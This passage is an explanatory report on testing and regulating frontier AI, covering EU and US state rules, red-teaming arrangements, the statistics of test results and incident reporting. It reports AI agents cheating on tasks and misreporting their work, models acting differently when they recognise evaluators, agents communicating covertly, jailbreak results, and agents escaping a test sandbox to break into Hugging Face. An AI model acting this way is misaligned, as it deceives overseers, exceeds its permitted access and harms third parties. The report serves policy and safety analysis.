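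Later amendments have not weakened these duties. The AI Omnibus, adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2, 2026 date on which the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Since then the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

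Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). That is a sensible place to start, because "adequate access" is one of the vaguest phrases in the Code.

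The office would struggle to repeat many tests itself. It had 145 staff in July, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's rule. A large developer must describe its approach to outside assessors in its framework and disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that none were involved.

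### Four ways to organise a test

Governments, contractors, the public and uninvited researchers all test frontier models. They differ most in what the developer lets them see.

Government institutes can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that private testers lack. Britain's institute, UK AISI, concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes how UK AISI attacked the model's biological safeguards. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI described that work in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*.

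Developers also engage specialists, which for GPT-5 included FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. Public competitions and bounties let large numbers of people try, and pay those who succeed. In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a model protected by its new classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Some researchers test models without being invited. The best-documented case is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reveal text it had memorised in training.

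| Exercise | Testers | Time | Access | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on GPT-5 | Not stated by OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | Prototypes and non-public details of the safeguards | Several ways past the model's refusals, most of which a separate monitor caught; one got past every layer |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Not stated by OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | The released product, after an early look at the system | Two unknown flaws that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time; OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
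| FAR.AI on GPT-5 | Not stated by OpenAI | 80 hours in one week | OpenAI's interface for software developers | Partial weaknesses, but no complete way past the safeguards |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | About 3,700 hours in one week | Chat only | Four people or teams got all eight answers, one of them with a single method that worked on every question |
| Nasr and colleagues on ChatGPT | 10 authors | Not stated; about $200 of queries | That of an ordinary customer | More than 10,000 passages of training data, some with personal contact details |

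The two GPT-5 tests show how much results depend on how the testing is arranged. UK AISI found a complete way past the biological safeguards, while FAR.AI did not. UK AISI's better access is a likely reason, but it may also have had more time, more people or a different version of the model. OpenAI added that anyone developing the successful attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account, so the attack was less useful to a criminal than it sounds.

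Anthropic's public challenge had more participants than its earlier bounty and succeeded where the bounty had failed. In the bounty, 183people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months without finding one method that worked on every question. But that prototype refused so many harmless requests that nobody would have wanted to use it, and Anthropic relaxed it before the public challenge. The later success may therefore be due as much to this change as to the larger crowd.

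The uninvited researchers found something OpenAI had missed, even though they had the least access. They told the company at the end of August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

### The risks of testing without permission

Such researchers often break the company's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find safety flaws, such as getting around safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney of people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney's bans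 on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, ruling that people do not violate it merely by using legitimate access for an improper purpose, but did not decide whether limits set only by contract count. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that security researchers have become targets under the first law, and that the second hampered their work so much that they requested an exemption. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

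Researchers also petitioned for an exemption from copyright law for AI safety work. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, not from copyright. That may be legally correct, but the researchers still face the same difficulties.

Fear of these penalties also distorts the evidence. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder problems, delayed their work or showed results only to friends. These observations come from conversations among the authors and colleagues, so they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

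### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

The 2024 paper proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith, respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had that role under their own policies.

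One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for the legal promise. A court would look afterwards at what the person did, and would not protect anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules. The technical promise is harder to defend, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while someone is using it to ask about pathogens. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or that companies offer an independent appeal after a suspension. The appeal seems safer for the most dangerous subjects, since a university that vouches for the wrong person may learn of its mistake too late.

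Companies might accept only friendly universities as partners for adversarial testing. They also cannot promise immunity from criminal law. Asking a model for certain images is a crime in some places whatever the motive, so governments would have to protect that kind of testing. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but safety research is broader than security research.

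A researcher with legal protection still needs somewhere to send the findings. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 others published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. MIT News summarises its three proposals: a standard form for reporting flaws, infrastructure at the large companies for receiving reports, and a system for sharing flaws between developers. Sharing is important because the same attack often works on several companies' models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* notes that researchers may report a flaw to only one developer, if they report it at all. Longpre is quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* as saying that some people post their methods on social media.

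A shared collection of working attacks would attract thieves, and a reporting form that is easy to fill in might bring in thousands of trivial complaints. People in computer security have dealt with both problems for decades. But a software flaw usually has a definite fix, whereas a developer may block one attack on a model and leave close variants working. The details of an attack could therefore stay dangerous long after the 90 days that security researchers usually wait before publishing.

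Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, although the paper described the scope as still ambiguous. Signatories of the EU Code have promised not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow its conditions. They have also promised to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. But the signatories choose these evaluators from applicants, and the promise not to retaliate does not clearly protect someone who never applied. Bounties can also be restrictive. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for attacks on its biological safeguards required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

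The reporting system is further behind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a shared reporting tool. Yet in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about attacks that work. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which OpenAI has invited in, but considers the reporting route broken for researchers without an invitation.

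### What counts as red teaming

In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to imitate a particular adversary and attack an organisation's defences. AI developers use the term more broadly, for the search for almost any flaw by almost anyone. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared published exercises and found that they differed in purpose, target, resources and what happened to the results. They warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

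A bare duty to test therefore gives regulators evidence that is hard to compare. Suppose Pellworth, Larkfield's less careful competitor, has ten employees type rude questions into its chatbot for an afternoon. It could report that it had "conducted adversarial testing with a team of ten", which sounds better than Larkfield's four outsiders. If Pellworth's team found no failures and Larkfield's found three, a reader might conclude that Pellworth's model was safer.

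A reporting standard could solve much of this by requiring every developer to disclose the harm it tested for, the testers' qualifications, hours and access, the model version, the definition of success and the results after any fix. The Code already requires signatories to give the AI Office most of these details, including how they drew out the model's abilities, how they scored the answers and what resources the evaluators had, but outsiders may see only a summary.

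No standard can ensure that a weak team finds what a strong one would. But the Code also requires developers to send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Officials could therefore have one group of specialists grade Larkfield's and Pellworth's transcripts with the same marking scheme. They could then notice, without running new tests, that Pellworth's employees had never asked about pathogens.

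## What a test result can and cannot show

Larkfield's transcripts would prove to officials that its product could give usable answers about pathogens, because they contain three. Pellworth's transcripts contain no failures, but that proves very little, since its testers may have asked the wrong questions.

Even people who try hard to break a model often fail. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people sent about two dozen AI models some 5.7 million messages in an attempt to break them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, counts 157,308 successful attacks by only 1,179 of the participants. The other three quarters could each truthfully have reported attacking frontier models without success.

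### Zero failures and the rule of three

A clean test does put a ceiling on how often a model fails, provided that the trials are independent and resemble the model's later use. Suppose the model fails on a share p of requests. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

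(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

When a model passes all n tests, statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper bound of 3/n on its true failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. That probability would also depend on what else was known about the model.

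If Larkfield's product passed 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 failures in a million comparable uses. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million. A bound of 0.1% is fine when the failure is a wrong recipe, but when the failure is help with a pathogen, a regulator cares about failures much rarer than any test of ordinary size can rule out.

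### Attackers and repeated trials

The rule of three is little help in estimating how often attackers will succeed, because they don't send a random sample of requests. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. Someone who picked a wording at random would almost never succeed, but an attacker can have a program try wordings until one works, then reuse it and post it online. The safeguard would then fail almost every time for anyone who used that wording.

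Tests are more useful when they measure how much effort an attack takes. The time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way, and a team that gave up on the newer model after an hour would probably have reported no problems.

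Trials can also be too similar. Suppose Pellworth writes 30 dangerous requests and has a program reword each of them 100 times, for 3,000 trials. If the model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others too, so most of the trials add little information. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of versions of each request and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With k = 100 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

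AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also affect each other's behaviour when they can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A thousand runs without cheating by agents working alone would therefore give no useful bound on how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

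Testers may not know that their agents are in contact. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before they attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Because these agents were in contact, treating their runs as independent trials would have been seriously misleading.

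### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

A regulator who pays a second team to repeat a test can use the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share is marked.

Suppose the first team finds n1 = 40 flaws in a model, the second finds n2 = 30, and m = 12 flaws are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team also found about 40% of the total. Its 40 flaws are 40% of 100. In general, the estimated total is

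N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chance variation in the overlap alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

The formula also depends on four assumptions:

- The developer does not change the model between the two tests.
- The teams work independently.
- Every flaw is equally easy to find.
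- Someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

The third assumption is almost certainly false, and it makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 200 flaws, 20 obvious and 180 obscure. The first team finds 16 of the obvious flaws and 24 of the obscure ones, and the second finds 12 and 18. On average, their lists would share 9.6 obvious flaws and 2.4 obscure ones, for a total of 12. The regulator would see the same figures as before and estimate 100 flaws, half the real number.

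Teams that read the same papers and use the same attack software will find the same flaws, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the subject between them, or if someone counts two wordings of one attack as separate flaws, because the overlap is then too small. Since most testers learn from the same sources, a regulator should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate also does not show how serious the flaws that no team found are.

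### Why measured ability is a minimum

Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers did not elicit the ability well. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do for someone with better elicitation methods.

The number of attempts can greatly affect a test result. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually fail if testers try once, but in 50 independent attempts it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The tools a model can use also matter. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that agents equipped with search or the ability to run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Developers can improve a model's performance by adding such tools, without further training, so a score from before release can be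 out of date months later.

For safeguards, by contrast, the effort a team needs to get past them is an upper bound on the protection they give. If one team needs seven hours, a better team might need only two.

Cheating weakens the lower-bound argument. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for instance, counted as cheating. When the instructions forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

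A high score reliably shows the least a model can do only if someone has checked how the model got it, and such checks can miss cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, reviewed old test logs for cheating and cautioned that its figures reflect only what its tool detected and are not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

### From a test score to harm in a laboratory

A model that answers biology questions better than an expert might still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless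 virus as a stand-in.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

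The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

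AI access made no significant difference to the main outcome. The difference in success at growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all participants, and significant among those who stayed to the end. The second result deserves less weight because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups in ways that random assignment did not control for. Participants with AI got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days earlier.

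The result does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only about a third of that share did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison, but it does suggest that AI did not increase success fivefold.

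The study also gives evidence on why the help was modest. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Forty percent of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

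These are also reasons why the result applies only to mid-2025 models. For most of the trial, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended. A later model that gave correct sequences could remove an obstacle that stopped many participants, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology models already make fewer such errors, and they advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could catch a model's mistakes, or require participants to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

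A regulator in December 2026 can take a method and a baseline from the trial. Repeating the trial with current models would take months, and developers would have released newer ones by then. A regulator that wants this kind of evidence may therefore need to run such trials continuously and choose tasks that more than 5% of novices can finish.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that assumption doubtful. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study from the research programme MATS and Apollo Research. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

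*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports the full results of the Transluce study in which different users appeared to set a model the same tasks. The researchers created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI researchers and executives, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity was used for the same four kinds of task, all unrelated to who the user was. The model, Anthropic's Claude, could see the user's name, email address and profession.

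With well-known AI figures, Claude behaved slightly differently from how it behaved with ordinary people:

- Its confidence that it would act as it had just said it would was 1.4 percentage points lower.
- Its estimate of its chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower.
- It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering 4 points more often when asked about its own behaviour.

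Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the first figure was 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist. The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

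Models seldom wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested. In the main experiment, Claude voiced this suspicion in 213 of 14,066 trials, or 1.5%. In the comparison across model families, the rates were 31% for the older model GLM-4.6, 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models in the study. The rates also depend on the test. Claude's rose to 4.0% when questions looked like a benchmark, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would voice suspicion in a long, elaborate safety test.

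Two of the models that almost never mentioned the user or the test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, still changed their behaviour significantly with the user's identity. A model's failure to mention its situation is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised it. Zhong and colleagues did not find obviously harmful behaviour, and recognising a famous researcher is not the same as recognising a test. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on real ones.

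For a regulator, a model's ability to recognise tests mainly reduces the value of good results. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model always passes a certain test. If an unsafe model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. If an unsafe model can often recognise the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that probability only to about 47%. In both cases, a failure shows that the model is unsafe, because a safe model always passes.

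### Comparing models by how often they cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which here means that an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is a model's average rate of cheating across the scenarios. Gray Swan and Faisal give these figures, among others:

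| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The largest differences are reliable, because all the models faced the same scenarios and chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 50.9%. A regulator would have good reason to ask why Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs. The table also shows that a developer's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

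The smaller differences are much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. To narrow the interval much, Gray Swan would need to add scenarios rather than repeats, because repeats of one scenario tend to give similar results.

Models with the same average score can also behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of work, but the second model would still sometimes cheat in the other kinds. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, which should help readers tell such cases apart.

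A low score on one test also doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates in the tracker, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five of their models in a British test on hacking tasks tried to cheat. That test used different tasks and some older models, so the results don't conflict.

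Different instructions could change how models rank. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning reduced cheating overall, but some models cheated more after being warned. Vaid's results suggest that a model with a low cheating rate when working alone could have a high rate in a team.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that outsiders can't judge the items. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker.

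Finally, the scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do, so a score of 4.1% doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on 4.1% of its users' tasks. Studies of real use can better estimate that rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, though it had deleted one it could not convert.

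## Which events must be reported

Zhang's coding sessions give some idea of how often agents misbehave in small ways. But 8,600 sessions are unlikely to include rare events, such as an agent injuring somebody or breaking into another company, so lawmakers require developers to report them. Developers only have to report events that meet the law's definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the event.

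### The choices behind a definition

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They identified seven choices that the designers of any reporting system have to make. California made them as follows in SB 53:

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
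| Goal | Learning from events, or holding someone accountable | Mainly learning, though the attorney general can see the reports |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Developers must report and the public may; the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports |
| Type of event | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security where someone gets at a model's weights |
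| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm, plus one narrow kind of near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for a developer's other models |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Officials know who reported, but the reports are exempt from public records requests |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Officials must review developers' reports and may pass them to other authorities |

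The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both goals, because people who expect a fine tend not to report their own mistakes. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots and other staff report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to send each report to the attorney general, who can sue them.

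The July breach illustrates the four stages of danger. A gap in a test environment's containment is a hazard. It becomes a situation once a developer puts a capable hacking agent inside the environment. An escape is a near miss if the agent does no damage and a harm event if it damages somebody's systems.

Lawmakers also have to decide how severe the harm must be, how directly the model must have caused it, whether events during training and testing count, and when the reporting period starts. A small exception can exclude a whole class of events. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

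### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Theft or tampering.** Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
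- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" it is under. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

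Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt and the damage is below the catastrophic threshold. A developer that lost control of a model would therefore have to report it if the model broke one person's finger, but not if it did $900 million of damage to companies' data without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the deception clause describes. The California Legislature's text doesn't define "loss of control", so developers have to work out for themselves what it means.

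The clauses apply to models that a developer uses only internally, and California's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the clauses apply during training, because a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, a model that misbehaves early in its first training run is not yet a frontier model.

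Every frontier developer in California and Illinois must report incidents, including those with too little revenue to be required to publish a framework. Companies that only use or test someone else's model don't have to report. Both states encourage developers to report incidents with their less powerful models, but don't require it.

This definition may spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws as signs of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models.

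### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

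The Act's definition is broader than the American one in three ways. A single death qualifies, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. An indirect causal link is enough. The Act also covers violations of rights, such as unlawful discrimination, which the state laws leave out. Wei and Heim call the definition somewhat ambiguous. For example, the rights clause does not require the breach to be serious, so one discriminatory hiring recommendation could arguably qualify.

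Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it. The Code's list of reportable events also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the unauthorized copying of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself.

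| Law | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | From January 2027 |
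| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

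When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds logs on a Monday that strongly suggest its model caused an injury, and confirms this three weeks later. Under the Illinois wording, Larkfield would have to report by Thursday. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the cause, and so had 15 days from then. Under the Code, the deadline period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

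The required contents differ even more. A report in Illinois must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer can choose whether to add to it later. Signatories of the Code must also describe the chain of events, their response and the root cause. They must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Wei and Heim favour this phased reporting for severe incidents because officials can decide quickly whether to respond while the company continues to investigate.

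### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena write that nobody appears to have told the agents to do this.

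The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

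Any reporting law that depends on what the developer knows can miss incidents the developer hasn't discovered. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, OpenAI might never have discovered an incident to report, and no deadline would have started. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI announced it.

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. State officials said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their conclusion is plausible given the law's wording. No one had stolen or altered OpenAI's weights. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but there were no known deaths or injuries. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack under catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below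 the required amount.

That leaves the deception clause, and Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions one at a time:

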